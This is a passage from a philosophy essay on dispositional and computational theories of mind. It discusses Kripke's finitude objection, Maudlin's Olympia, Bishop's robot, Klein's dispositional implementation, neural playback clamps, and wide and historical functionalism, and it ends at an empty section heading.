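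It seems natural to ask what the machine would do with a larger register, the part that stores the number, but the answer depends on how we enlarge it. An ordinary adder is a row of identical circuits, one for each bit. Each circuit adds two bits and any carry from the circuit before it, then passes its own carry to the next. If we attach eight more of these circuits, the machine can store the missing 1 and returns 300. But we could also attach eight more bits of storage and a part that resets them to zero after every sum, and the machine would still return 44.

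| Machine | 200 + 100 | 40,000 + 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 44 | Too large to enter |
| 16 bits, carry passed on | 300 | 4,464 |
| 16 bits, extra bits reset to zero | 44 | 112 |

What the 8-bit machine would do with a larger register depends on which of the 16-bit machines we count as the same machine with more room. The one that passes the carry on seems more natural, because it repeats a part the 8-bit machine already has, whereas the one that resets the extra bits needs a new kind of part. This is a fair reason to call the 8-bit machine an adder, but it depends on how we prefer to extend the machine, since nothing the 8-bit machine itself does favours one extension over the other.

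The 16-bit machine that passes the carry on also overflows, for example when adding 40,000 and 30,000. A row of *n* circuits performs addition modulo 2ⁿ, however large *n* is. Only an endless row, which nobody can build, would give the sum of every pair of numbers.

### Kripke on machines that break down

Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote to his book and in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out the lecture from a transcript. The lecture's main target is a version of functionalism that compares the mind to a computer program. On this view, when someone multiplies in her head, her brain runs a certain program, which could also run on gears or electronic circuits.

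The functionalist has to say what makes a program one for multiplying. A brain has limited storage, so it is realistic to compare it to a finite automaton, a machine whose storage is bounded. Kripke explained in the lecture that finite automata can add but can't multiply, so none of them could meet the criterion of giving the right product for every pair of numbers. If the digits arrive one column at a time, a machine that adds has to remember only the carry. (The 8-bit adder is more limited, because it has to hold the whole result at once.) In multiplication, the amount to remember grows with the numbers.

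A functionalist could instead compare the brain to a Turing machine, which has unlimited storage. But a Turing machine is an abstract program, and any physical device that runs it will sometimes malfunction and eventually break down. The device's outputs will therefore fit other functions equally well, such as "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if both are below some enormous number *N*, and 0 otherwise.

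The functionalist may reply that the device would always give the product if it never malfunctioned. Kripke's answer, which Burgess considers the most important point in the lecture, is that a device malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and we can't learn from physics what anything is supposed to do. We can say only that a device malfunctions as a realisation of a particular program. For example, the 8-bit machine malfunctions with 200 and 100 if its program is addition, but not if its program is addition modulo 256. We don't notice this with an ordinary calculator because we take the designer's intentions for granted, but we can't do that with a brain or with a calculator that fell from the sky.

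*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual explanation of how a physical device computes a function escapes these criticisms without becoming circular. Another possible defence comes from followers of David Lewis, who think that some functions are more natural than others, regardless of which ones people find simple. A device might then count as computing a natural function that its outputs approximately fit. Burgess finds this hard to believe. Even if it is true, it helps more with quus and nultiplication, which change abruptly at an arbitrary number, than with addition modulo 256, which is as orderly as addition.

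Kripke thought that his argument would also work against functionalists like Lewis, who define mental states by their causal roles. Burgess doesn't see how, but one way is to apply it to the phrase "tends to cause". Suppose a functionalist says that meaning plus is a state that tends to cause people to give sums. In the woman with ordinary limits, this state also tends to cause the answers that skaddition requires, because they are the same answers. To distinguish addition from skaddition, the functionalist has to say what the state would cause in somebody with more time and memory. The functionalist has less need to do this for pain, because most people can easily groan and wince.

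### Do our limits mask a disposition to add?

C. B. Martin and John Heil proposed in 1998 that people are disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, but that finks or masks sometimes stop them. Handfield and Bird explain that Kripke's objections assume the simple conditional analysis, which finks and masks refute. If a loud noise distracts a woman and she forgets to carry a digit, she may still have been disposed to give the right answer, with the noise masking her disposition. If a very long sum confuses her so much that she no longer grasps addition, the sum acts as a fink.

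Handfield and Bird accept this for the noise, which comes from outside her. But they also describe Saul, who has silence, coffee, pencils and paper, and still forgets to carry when he adds 187 and 23. Here the interference comes from inside him. They argue that when something inside a thing permanently prevents a response, the thing lacks the disposition to give that response, rather than having it masked.

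They support this with the example of Joon, whose body doesn't produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the lactose in milk. When Joon mixes lactase into his milk, he avoids the usual discomfort but is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body produces its own lactase. Nobody would say that Jim is lactose intolerant too and that his lactase masks it.

Whether a thing has a disposition depends on what we count as part of it. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, even if a safety mechanism is set to drop boron rods into it. The pile, rods and mechanism together have no such disposition, because that system includes the mechanism that would prevent the meltdown.

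Michael Fara objected that some internal masks leave a disposition in place. A man who gets stomach aches from lemons can protect himself for an hour by drinking milk first, but he is still disposed to get a stomach ache from lemons. Fara conceded that a permanent operation on the man's gut would remove the disposition. Handfield and Bird are willing to make this exception for temporary masks, which would let a drunk Saul keep his disposition to add. The exception doesn't cover his inability to hold twenty-digit numbers in his head, because that is permanent.

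Lewis had allowed that a thing with a built-in fink could be disposed both to break and not to break when struck. Martin and Heil could likewise say that Saul has two conflicting dispositions. Given a sum that would take at least 200 years to work out, he would be disposed to give the right answer and also to wither and decay before finishing. But then he would also have dispositions that match deviant rules, and something would have to make his disposition to add, rather than one of the others, determine what he means. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem. They don't think it is insoluble, but they say that no defender of the dispositional account has begun to solve it.

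Handfield and Bird raise three problems for the idea that a part of Saul's brain adds and has none of his limits. They compare a brain to a calculator with a ten-digit display and memory. The calculator can't handle longer numbers, but one could blame the display and memory and say that the processor adds perfectly. The first problem is that any part of the brain is made of matter that decays, so it has limits of its own. Second, without the memory, the processor may only add single digits with a carry, which doesn't look much like a disposition to add long numbers. Third, we would need a reason to let the processor alone determine what the whole calculator is disposed to do, when the processor and memory together have a different disposition. The second problem also applies to the 8-bit adder. The limit of 255 doesn't apply to one of its circuits, but only because that circuit never deals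 with anything larger than a bit and a carry.

The objection is strong against Martin and Heil's treatment of finitude but weaker against their treatment of occasional errors. Saul's poor concentration may be permanent, but each lapse soon passes, and he would probably get 187 + 23 right on most attempts. If so, his lapses are more like the hour after the milk than the operation on the gut. This explanation doesn't apply to a man who says that 6 + 5 is 10 every time he is asked.

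### Building a long sum out of short steps

Jared Warren defended dispositionalism in 2020 by dividing long sums into steps. As Guardo explains Warren's view, most of us can't say at once what 1,091 + 2,906 is, but we are disposed to work through the columns and arrive at 3,997. Nobody is disposed to work through a sum that would take longer than her lifetime, but for each column of such a sum, she is disposed to add its digits. Warren calls this collection of dispositions a composite disposition to give the answer.

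This seems the most promising answer to finitude, because the woman can take each step with the brain she has, and no single step takes her 200 years. She is disposed to move on to the next column whenever there is one. She is not disposed to follow the extra instruction a sceptic might add, which is to write 5 if there are more than a trillion columns, so we have a reason to leave it out. She can also use the same brain for every column, whereas the 8-bit adder needs a new circuit for a ninth bit. Still, she has the composite disposition only in a stretched sense, since she would never produce the complete answer.

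To deal with error, Warren counts only dispositions that meet three conditions. The person must give the answer in the overwhelming majority of situations, she must tend to reach it again when she rechecks, and nothing may be interfering with her cognitive functioning. This excludes answers she gives when drunk and most answers that result from a forgotten carry. It doesn't obviously exclude the man's belief that 6 + 5 is 10, because he gives that answer reliably and rechecking doesn't change it. To exclude it, Warren would have to say that something is interfering with the man's thinking, and explain what.

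Guardo asks why the dispositions that meet these conditions, rather than the person's many others, should determine what she means. Replying that these dispositions produce the right answers would be circular, because those answers are right only if she means plus. Guardo argues that even if Warren's conditions pick out addition, this shows only that the proposal avoids an absurd result. We would still need to explain why meaning depends on those conditions.

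In *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, Berg (2025) attacks the condition about rechecking. The counterexample is someone who works out 68 + 57 repeatedly, using quus on prime-numbered attempts and addition on the others. She answers 5 on the second, third, fifth and seventh attempts, and so on, and 125 on the rest. Prime-numbered attempts make up 25 of the first 100 but fewer than 8% of the first million, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero. By Warren's definition, 125 is therefore her stable answer and her 5s are mistakes, even if she was following her rule perfectly.

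We could find out more by asking her about the 5s. She would presumably take them back if they were slips and defend them if they followed from her rule. But then we would be relying on more than her disposition to answer sums.

### Using more dispositions, or less demanding ones

In *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism*, Podlaskowski (2010) explains the content of a thought by a whole network of dispositions, in reply to an objection by Paul Boghossian. Someone may come to believe that there are magpies nearby because she sees one, or because she finds droppings and believes they come from magpies. Endlessly many other beliefs could lead her to the same conclusion. Boghossian argued that explaining the belief by a single disposition to respond to magpies requires specifying conditions in which none of these other beliefs plays a part, and that this can't be done without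 mentioning beliefs. Podlaskowski replies that the other beliefs need not all be excluded, because the connections between beliefs are themselves dispositions and help to fix the content.

A network could also help with systematic error, though Podlaskowski sets that problem aside. Suppose the man who says that 6 + 5 is 10 puts six apples next to five others, counts eleven, and is embarrassed about his answer. We then have good reason to say that he meant plus and made a mistake. If he insists that the eleven apples are irrelevant, we have less reason to say so. But a larger network doesn't help with finitude, because his dispositions to count and to check his work are also limited. Podlaskowski also requires that the dispositions show themselves "under appropriate conditions", but takes no position on those conditions.

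In *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, Båve agrees with Kripke that meaning plus cannot be a disposition to give every sum, because people make errors and are finite. He compares requiring such a disposition to requiring that people who mean prime by "prime" be disposed to tell, of every number, whether it is prime. In his view, having a concept should require only a disposition to accept something obvious. For plus, he suggests an inference like the one from "there are *m* apples and *n* pears" to "there are *m* + *n* things that are apples or pears."

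The account he works out in detail concerns the concept AND. In outline, a person has this concept if two things are true of her for any propositions *p* and *q*:

1. If she considered inferring *p*, or *q*, from "*p* and *q*", and had no motivating reason not to, she would immediately infer it.
2. If she considered inferring "*p* and *q*" from *p* together with *q*, and had no motivating reason not to, she would immediately infer it.

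Båve thinks these conditions cover every psychological exception. Someone who is too distracted to think about the inference isn't considering it, and a philosopher with an unusual theory of logic may have a motivating reason to reject it. But a neuron may also fail to fire for no psychological reason, so Båve requires only that the two statements be true of the person sufficiently often.

This deals well with error. People forget to carry when they add, but they hardly ever make a mistake when they conclude that grass is green from the proposition that snow is white and grass is green. Finitude is a harder problem, because the account applies to any two propositions, including ones too long for anyone to keep in mind. We can invent a concept that works like AND for propositions of up to a billion words and differently for longer ones. To show that a woman has AND and not this other concept,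 Båve would have to say what she would infer if she considered a longer proposition, and she could consider one only with a very different mind. If he limited the account to propositions she can consider, she would meet the conditions for both concepts.

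## Whether unused parts of a machine matter to its mental states

Some questions about what a person would do, such as what she would say about a ten-billion-digit sum, require us to imagine more time and memory than anyone has, but most are far more ordinary. A woman who has a toothache for five minutes would have answered the phone if it had rung during that time, but it didn't. If her mental states depend on what she would do, they may depend on parts of her brain that played no part in what happened in those five minutes.

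Unused parts of a machine are a particular problem for computationalism, the view that a system has a given mental state because it runs a certain program. A program specifies a response to every input, but any one run uses only part of the program.

### Could a rock run a program?

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that ordinary objects run every finite automaton that takes no input, a simple kind of program that only steps from one state to the next. David Chalmers restates the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). One such program alternates between states A and B, and a rock can be said to run it between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. If s₁ is the set of states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the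 set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇, we can define A as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and B as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the program requires. The same method works for any other program without inputs. If running the right program were enough for having a mind, the rock would have one.

Chalmers thinks the objection that these groupings are artificial is hard to make precise. He objects instead that the rock merely happens to go through the sequence. To run the program, it would have to go from A to B however it came to be in A, but a slightly different gust of wind at 12:03 might have put it in a state with no label. The program may also include states C and D that don't come up in these seven minutes. The rock would then also have to go from C to D if it were in C, and Putnam's grouping doesn't determine which states of the rock would count as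 C.

Chalmers requires these counterfactuals to hold, as a law of nature would, in all or perhaps most situations in which the system is in the relevant state, not just in those most like the actual one. He leaves open whether to exclude extraordinary surroundings. So he needs a rule for choosing conditions too, though only to exclude extreme cases.

This requirement is easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a separate series of states, so we can match a new series to any of the program's states that have not come up yet. Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial runs every program that takes no inputs. He concludes that such programs are too simple to describe a mind. He says a wind-up toy could go through the same series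 of states as he does, but "cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way".

Allowing inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. Imagine a program that takes a number, tests at length whether it is prime, and then outputs 0 either way. A device that outputs 0 without testing anything behaves identically. If we give it a dial and a record of all its past inputs, we can match its states to those of the prime-tester so that every counterfactual is true. Chalmers therefore describes minds with programs whose states have many components. Each component has to be in its own region of the system, and the system has to respond correctly to every combination of their states. A false match is still possible in principle, but every component would have to record the previous states of all the others. With three components, the records would triple in length at each step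 and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after 100 steps, which is too long for any real rock to store.

### A program with two branches

Under Chalmers's requirement, unused states matter to whether a system runs a program, so rocks don't count as running programs. For example, a small machine might have a light sensor, a switch and two units, R and G. If the light is red, the switch sends a pulse to R, which makes the machine say "stop". If the light is green, the switch sends a pulse to G, which makes it say "go".

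We shine a red light on the machine, and it says "stop". Then we repeat the run with G removed, with the wire to G cut, or with a wedge placed beside G's moving part so that the part would jam if it moved. Finally, we restore G but bypass the switch, so that any light sends a pulse to R.

| Machine | Red light | Green light | Active with red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | "Stop" | "Go" | Sensor, switch, R |
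| G removed | "Stop" | Silence | Sensor, switch, R |
| G disconnected | "Stop" | Silence | Sensor, switch, R |
| G blocked | "Stop" | Silence | Sensor, switch, R |
| Switch bypassed | "Stop" | "Stop" | Sensor, R |

Only the intact machine runs the two-branch program. Suppose that running this program on a red light were what it takes to experience red. Putting the wedge beside G would then end the experience, although the wedge touches nothing and every active part still does exactly what it did before.

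Bypassing the switch is different, because the switch did something in the original run. If bypassing it changed the experience, we could explain the change by what the switch no longer does.

A computationalist could say that the experience requires only the part of the program that handles red lights. But she still thinks that running some program is sufficient for the experience, and whichever program she picks, we can build a machine that runs it with almost all of its parts idle.

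### Maudlin's lazy machine

Tim Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, described how to build such a machine, in order to show that three claims can't all be true:

1. There is a program such that any machine running it on certain data has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
2. Nothing has that experience unless it is running a program that does more than produce a fixed result.
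3. What a system experiences during a period depends only on the physical activity in it during that period.

The first two belong to computationalism. Maudlin calls the third the supervenience thesis, and supports it by pointing out that experiences happen at particular times and that stimulating parts of the brain can produce them at those times. A pain exists entirely in being felt, so it is hard to see how an object that has no effect on the system during the pain could make any difference to the pain.

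The construction goes as follows:

1. Start with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs the program. Her data are in a row of water troughs, each either full or empty, and she fills or empties them as she goes.
2. Note which troughs she visits when she runs on the data that are supposed to give her a toothache. Rearrange them so that she visits them from left to right. If she goes back to one, put a second trough at the later position and join the two with a pipe.
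3. Replace Klara with an arm that moves from left to right and fills or empties each trough as she did. The arm does the same thing whatever is in the troughs, so it runs no interesting program and, by claim 2, has no toothache.
4. At each trough, add a float and a copy of Klara, with her gears jammed in the state she would be in at that step. If a trough's contents differ from those in the original run, its float will move and pull a chain. The chain will release that copy of Klara, which will take over from the arm.

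Maudlin calls the finished machine Olympia. Olympia would do what the program requires on any data, so it runs the program and, by claim 1, has a toothache. But on the original data no float moves, no chain tightens and every copy of Klara stays still. Only the arm operates, and it moves just as it did before Maudlin added the other parts. So by claim 3, either Olympia and the arm both have a toothache or neither does.

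To answer the objection that adding so much machinery must change the physical activity, Maudlin hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara, where it touches nothing. If a chain released the gears, they would jam on the metal, so Olympia no longer runs the program. According to the computationalist, the metal has stopped her toothache. In another version, the chains slowly rust over many runs, and the toothache stops the moment they become too weak to pull out the blocks.

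One could also reply that physical activity includes facts about what would have happened in other circumstances, so the metal does change the activity. Maudlin compares the case to a pinball machine in which the ball always takes the same path. Removing pins that the ball never touches might change the path of a ball launched differently, but it changes nothing about this ball's journey. This seems right, and a computationalist who says otherwise is stretching the word "activity" to include whatever she needs.

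The computationalist would do better to reject claim 3 openly and say that experience depends on structure as well as activity. Maudlin sees a serious problem with this. Suppose that neuroscientists record every neuron in a man's brain during two periods and find exactly the same firing. They would infer that his experience was the same. The computationalist has to say that he may have been unconscious the second time, because somebody had cut a connection between neurons that weren't involved.

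Colin Klein (2019) points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin assumes the right counterfactual requirements do stop ordinary objects from running every program. Maudlin's argument is therefore a problem even for people who accept Chalmers's answer to Putnam's conclusion about rocks. Chalmers acknowledged this in a footnote, saying that Maudlin's argument needed a detailed treatment of its own.

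Maudlin's argument also avoids a weakness in Zuboff's story of the scattered brain. The cartridges in that story keep playing regardless of what the other neurons do, so a computationalist can say that the program stopped running when the scientists installed them. A computationalist can't say this about Olympia, which would respond correctly to any change in its data.

### Toothaches and beliefs

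Claim 3 is much less plausible for beliefs than for toothaches. A woman can believe there is beer in the fridge while thinking about something else all afternoon. If someone disabled all the parts of her brain that would produce the responses that go with this belief, we could reasonably say she no longer had it, even if her afternoon went exactly as it would have otherwise.

Maudlin allows that intelligence and understanding seem more dispositional than toothaches, but doubts that this saves a computational account of them. We could build an Olympia whose arm goes through the steps of solving a problem. She would solve it intelligently if the pieces of metal were out of the way and stupidly if they were in place, though she would go through the same steps for the same reasons either way.

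I think whether Olympia understands this kind of problem is a separate question from whether she solved this one intelligently. Her understanding depends partly on how she would handle a slightly different problem, and with the metal in place she would jam, so it isn't strange for idle machinery to matter to it. But it is strange to say that the metal made this particular solution a stupid one. Dispositionalists about belief can accept Maudlin's point about the solution and still take the idle machinery into account when they ask what she understands.

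### Removing a robot's branches one at a time

Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaches a similar conclusion with a thought experiment about a robot, R1, that looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour. R1's program has the same detailed organisation as a system that we know to be conscious, so Bishop supposes that R1 experiences bright red. He then deletes the program branches that R1 doesn't take, one at a time. After enough deletions, R1 becomes R2, which goes through the same states in a fixed order and would do so whatever was in front of it.

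If R2 experiences nothing, the experience of red must have faded or disappeared at some point in the series from R1 to R2. But each robot differs from the one before only in lacking some steps that neither takes while looking at the square. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting unused steps could affect the experience, and concludes that R1 and R2 experience the same thing.

The strength of this argument depends on how Bishop deletes the branches. He replaces each step that depends on the input with one that doesn't. In the two-light machine, that would mean bypassing the switch as well as removing G. If R1 has parts that carry out each test, removing the tests changes what happens inside it during the run. Bishop could avoid this objection by leaving the tests in place and deleting only what would have followed a different result. But the resulting robot would still be somewhat sensitive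 to colour. When shown a green square, for example, it would stop instead of calling it red.

He also argues that sensitivity to input can't matter, because R1 might lose it through a fault. Suppose damage to the link from its camera leaves the image of a red square permanently in its memory. R1 would report red whatever it was facing, but its program would be running on the same data as before, so its experience should be the same. This shows that R1 doesn't need a working camera, but not that the rest of the program is irrelevant, since R1 would still respond differently if someone changed the image in its memory. Chalmers says much the same about people who can't see, hear or move. Their brains would still respond to stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex, so we can count that stimulation as the input.

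Bishop ultimately concludes that if R1 is conscious, so is every open physical system, including rocks. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends this argument, known as "Dancing with Pixies", and extends it to clouds, rivers and the economy. However, the step from R2 to a rock is large, because each state of R2 produces the next through the working of its parts, while the rock's states match the program only because we chose the labels after seeing what the rock did. Someone could agree with Bishop that unused branches don't matter and still think this difference matters.

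### Klein's dispositional theory

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, describes a conflict between the claim that consciousness depends on activity and the claim that computation depends on structure, much of which may be idle. He proposes to resolve it with a different theory of what it takes to run a program. On this theory, the activity of computing consists entirely of changes in the intrinsic properties of the parts that carry it out. Structure that takes no part in those changes isn't required, so a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

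On this theory, the machine without G still runs the program on red lights, though not on green ones, and the wedge makes no difference to a red run. The theory's verdict on Olympia depends on whether we count the arm's movements as carrying out the program's steps. The idle copies of Klara don't affect that verdict, with or without metal between the gears.

The theory still needs some counterfactuals, or it would again count rocks as having mental states. It must be true that a pulse would make R say "stop", and that R would say it because of its internal makeup. The theory therefore gives priority to the dispositions of the parts that actually change during a run, and places no requirement on what G would do.

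Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's attempt to rescue computational theories from Maudlin and Bishop fails. One difficulty is that active parts have unused responses too. Suppose a neuron works as an AND gate, and both of its inputs are active throughout a run. If we lower its threshold so that it becomes an OR gate, it still fires exactly as before. If the experience depends on which kind of gate it is, then Maudlin's problem arises again within a single neuron. If it doesn't, because only responses to triggers that actually occurred count, then a system very much like Chalmers's wind-up toy, whose parts could each do just one thing, might have the same experience as a brain.

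According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Klein has also pointed out that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have become active. This seems to help those who reject Maudlin's third claim, because the metal between Klara's gears also blocks mechanisms. But the mechanisms that an anaesthetic blocks would have become active during the operation, so the drug changes what happens in the patient's brain, whereas the metal blocks only what would have happened if Olympia's data had been different.

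### A device that stands by and does nothing

In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), Gidon, Aru and Larkum imagined recording the activity of every neuron in someone's brain during a conscious experience and then playing it back into the same neurons. They simulated a small version in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025). Their artificial subject has two input nodes and five connected neurons. Green light turns on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turns on only one node, and only one neuron fires.

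The researchers recorded each neuron's voltage under green light and played it back with a simulated voltage clamp. The clamp constantly compares the neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current whenever the two differ. When they showed the subject a red light while playing back the green recording, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they showed it a green light, the clamp injected no current because the neurons' voltages already matched the recording.

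In that last case, the neurons' activity is the same as it would be with the clamp off. But with the clamp on, they would have followed the green recording whatever the light was. Gidon and colleagues conclude that the clamp degrades the computation without affecting the activity, which they regard as a challenge to the idea that consciousness arises from computation. The argument doesn't require five simulated neurons to be conscious, because one could in principle clamp any network in the same way.

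The clamp is less of a problem than Maudlin's pieces of metal for someone who thinks dispositions are intrinsic. It would stop the neurons from responding normally to a red light, but it hasn't changed anything inside them. On this view, the neurons are still disposed to respond in the usual way, and the clamp would only mask that disposition, as packing material masks a cup's fragility. If the computation depends on the neurons' own dispositions, it is intact too.

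Someone who thinks the relevant dispositions are extrinsic can't give this reply. Chalmers takes such a view in *Twenty-First Excursus*, a discussion prompted by Fisher's Pulselings. He concedes that two brains could be exact duplicates at a moment and still differ in what they are thinking. He proposes that mental states depend on a creature's intrinsic properties together with its local dispositions, which are its dispositions to go from one intrinsic state straight to another. Paula's pulses count because they affect what her brain is disposed to do next. Her history and more distant surroundings count only if they affect these dispositions.

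If pulses count because they affect what a brain would do next, a clamp seems to count too. Chalmers considers a similar case, in which a human has arrived on Pulse World but the first pulse hasn't reached her yet. He says his intuitions are unclear both about whether her local dispositions have changed and about whether her mental states have. Where there is a definite fact about her mental state, as there may be about an experience, he suggests refining our notion of a disposition so that the two change together. That would keep his view consistent, but it would use her experience to decide which dispositions she has, whereas a dispositionalist who wants to explain experience needs to use her dispositions to determine what she experiences.

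Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to specify the right counterfactuals without relying on an observer's labels. In earlier work, they identified a system's states by the outputs it would give to every possible series of inputs. They now think this leaves out too much, because a table of stored replies could have the same outputs as a brain. So they also ask how each part of the system would respond if something disturbed the other parts. They leave the choice of which disturbances and responses count to theories of consciousness, so idle machinery could still matter. If we pulled the metal block out of one of Klara's copies, she would start to run, but with the block in place she would jam. The block therefore makes a difference if pulling it out is one of the disturbances that count.

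The answer also depends on whether we count the clamp as part of the system. If we do, disturbing one of the neurons would have almost no effect, because the clamp would correct the change at once. If we count it as part of the surroundings, the answer depends on how the neurons would respond without it. As with the uranium and its safety rods, we have to decide where the system ends before we can say what it is disposed to do.

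## Choosing conditions by surroundings, history, population or fit

To say what a system would do, we have to choose which bodies, places and disturbances to imagine for it. We might base the choice on its current surroundings, its past, other creatures of its kind, or the sort of world that would suit it best. Philosophers have defended each of these rules. The rules give much the same answers for a healthy person at home, but they use different facts and give different answers in stranger cases.

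### Actual surroundings

Wide functionalists choose the conditions by a system's actual surroundings. They hold that the causal role of a mental state extends through the body and into the world. On this view, wanting an apple tends to make a person's hand close around an apple, not merely to send certain signals down the nerves of her arm. Gilbert Harman defended this view in the 1980s. Robert Wilson later argued that even computation can extend beyond the head, since someone who multiplies with pencil and paper carries out some of the steps on the paper.

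To find out what a system would do, we leave it where it is and change only the trigger. This easily handles the case of Edna and Paula, whose brains are in exactly the same state between two pulses of radiation. To find out what Paula believes, we ask how her brain would respond in her own body, with the pulses arriving as usual. For Edna, we ask how her brain would respond in a human body on Earth, where there are no pulses.

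The rule specifies a body and a place, but not which interferences to ignore. A cup's actual surroundings may include packing material, and a patient's actual body may contain curare. If we left everything as it is, we would have to conclude that the patient isn't disposed to groan, so a wide functionalist needs some other reason to leave the drug out.

Fisher has a different objection, which starts from what he calls the principle of mental inertia. According to this principle, changes outside a creature's head don't significantly change the course of its mental states unless they also change something inside the head. If surgeons suddenly moved a woman's brain to a vat, for example, her train of thought would continue until the new inputs began to affect it.

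Suppose someone moves Edna's and Paula's brains into identical vats between one pulse and the next. By the principle of mental inertia, Edna is still afraid that her saxophone will squeak, and Paula is still surprised that her exit has come so soon. But the two brains are exactly alike, and now their surroundings are too. A wide functionalist can therefore no longer explain the difference, and has to say that Edna and Paula are in the same mental state.

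Fisher doesn't try to prove the principle. He thinks we are strongly committed to it, so the wide functionalist has to explain why it is wrong. He also thinks it explains why so many people believe that mental states depend only on what is in the head. They start from the thought that nobody can change their mental states just by changing things outside their heads. That thought is compatible with mental states also depending on the past, which nobody can change.

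A wide functionalist could reply that we already accept that some mental states can change when only the surroundings do. Fisher himself sets aside thoughts such as "that cup is chipped", which may concern a different cup as soon as someone swaps the one in front of us. He also sets aside knowledge, which a person loses when a change elsewhere makes her belief false. But these cases concern what a thought is about or whether it is true. It is harder to believe that moving a brain could instantly turn surprise into fear.

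A better reply is that the principle is plausible only when a brain can carry on by itself for a while. The woman's train of thought continues in the vat because her neurons keep working as they did before. Paula's neurons need the next pulse to do that, and in a vat without pulses it never comes. Her surprise can last less than a hundredth of a second longer, which may be too short for there to be any fact about whether she is still surprised. Fisher can't easily avoid this by making the pulses less frequent. The pulses have to shape each step of Paula's thinking, so if they came once an hour, she would have to think extremely slowly, and the gap between pulses would still be short compared with the time she takes to have a thought.

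The wide functionalist could also count a brain's surroundings over the past minute. Edna and Paula would then differ even in the vats, because a moment ago one was on a stage and the other was on a motorway. Fisher mentions that such hybrid views are possible. But this view is partly a rule about history, and we would need a reason to go back one minute rather than one second or ten years.

### Making the surroundings part of the system

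Someone might avoid having to choose a system's surroundings by counting them as part of the system. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, do this for intelligence, which they define as the disposition to perform tasks. They argue that this disposition belongs to the agent together with some of its environment, tools and companions, which they call an agent-in-context, and not to the agent alone.

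Barack and Jaegle's model is a battery, a wire and a socket, which together are disposed to light any bulb that someone screws in. None of the six smaller combinations of these parts can light a bulb, so the disposition belongs to the whole. They also describe three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto is trying to reach a museum in Manhattan and turns corners at random, but he eventually gets there because the street grid limits how far he can go wrong. Notto has directions in a notebook and gets there sooner. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods, where there is no grid, and never finds his car. They conclude that the streets and the notebook are part of what navigates.

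This may include too much, because Otto can't navigate without oxygen either. Barack and Jaegle point out that a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. They therefore suggest leaving out anything the agent needs for every type of task. Otto would also need oxygen to play tennis or do arithmetic, so oxygen isn't part of the system, but the notebook is. They don't expect this to settle every case.

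If we apply this test to Paula, the pulses are like oxygen, because Pulselings need them for everything they do. So the pulses are not part of the system that drives the car, and we still have to decide whether to assume they are present when we ask what the system would do.

The argument also relies on a controversial claim about finks. Barack and Jaegle hold that if a system would not give a response, then either it lacks the disposition or we have identified the wrong system. A live wire that goes dead as soon as someone connects it seems to be a counterexample. They acknowledge this, but reply that "actual wires do not fink". However, a common household fuse can make a live wire go dead in much this way.

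Even if they are right about intelligence, their view would be hard to extend to belief. A New Yorker who wakes up in a desert can't walk to the museum. The system she is now part of has lost the disposition to get there, but she hasn't forgotten where the museum is.

### History

Teleofunctionalists hold that a mental state depends on the functions of a creature's parts, and that the parts have those functions because of how they came to be there. Fisher prefers this view, and Ruth Millikan gave it its most detailed form in 1984.

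A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they thumped, so pumping is the heart's function. Millikan uses the same past successes to define normal conditions as those we would have to mention to explain how ancestral hearts pumped blood when they did. These include a supply of oxygen and a closed set of blood vessels.

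Normal conditions in this sense need not be common. A sperm's tail has the function of taking it to an egg, though nearly all sperm die on the way. Sperm have tails today because a few earlier sperm reached an egg, so the normal conditions are the ones those few encountered. This is an advantage over saying that a disposition shows itself in *usual* conditions, which would give the wrong result for sugar on PureWater.

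Millikan also applies this to signals. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Even if most slaps are false alarms, the slap is supposed to indicate danger, because diving helped the ancestors of today's beavers only when there was danger. We can therefore call a slap at a falling branch a mistake without knowing how often beavers make it.

The rule gives the answers that Fisher wants about Edna and Paula. Paula's ancestors survived with the help of pulses and Edna's without them, so we should ask what Paula's brain would do with pulses and what Edna's would do without them. Moving the brains into vats doesn't change their pasts, so the rule is also consistent with mental inertia.

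Learning can do in one lifetime what selection does over many. This is why we treat the woman whose arm links surgeons mixed up differently from someone who grew up with crossed links. The woman's links are faulty because all her practice was with the old ones. The other person learned by trial and error which brain activity lifts which arm, so for them the crossed links are normal. The woman will presumably adapt too, and at some point it will be wrong to call her links faulty, but her history doesn't determine exactly when.

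### What the past leaves open

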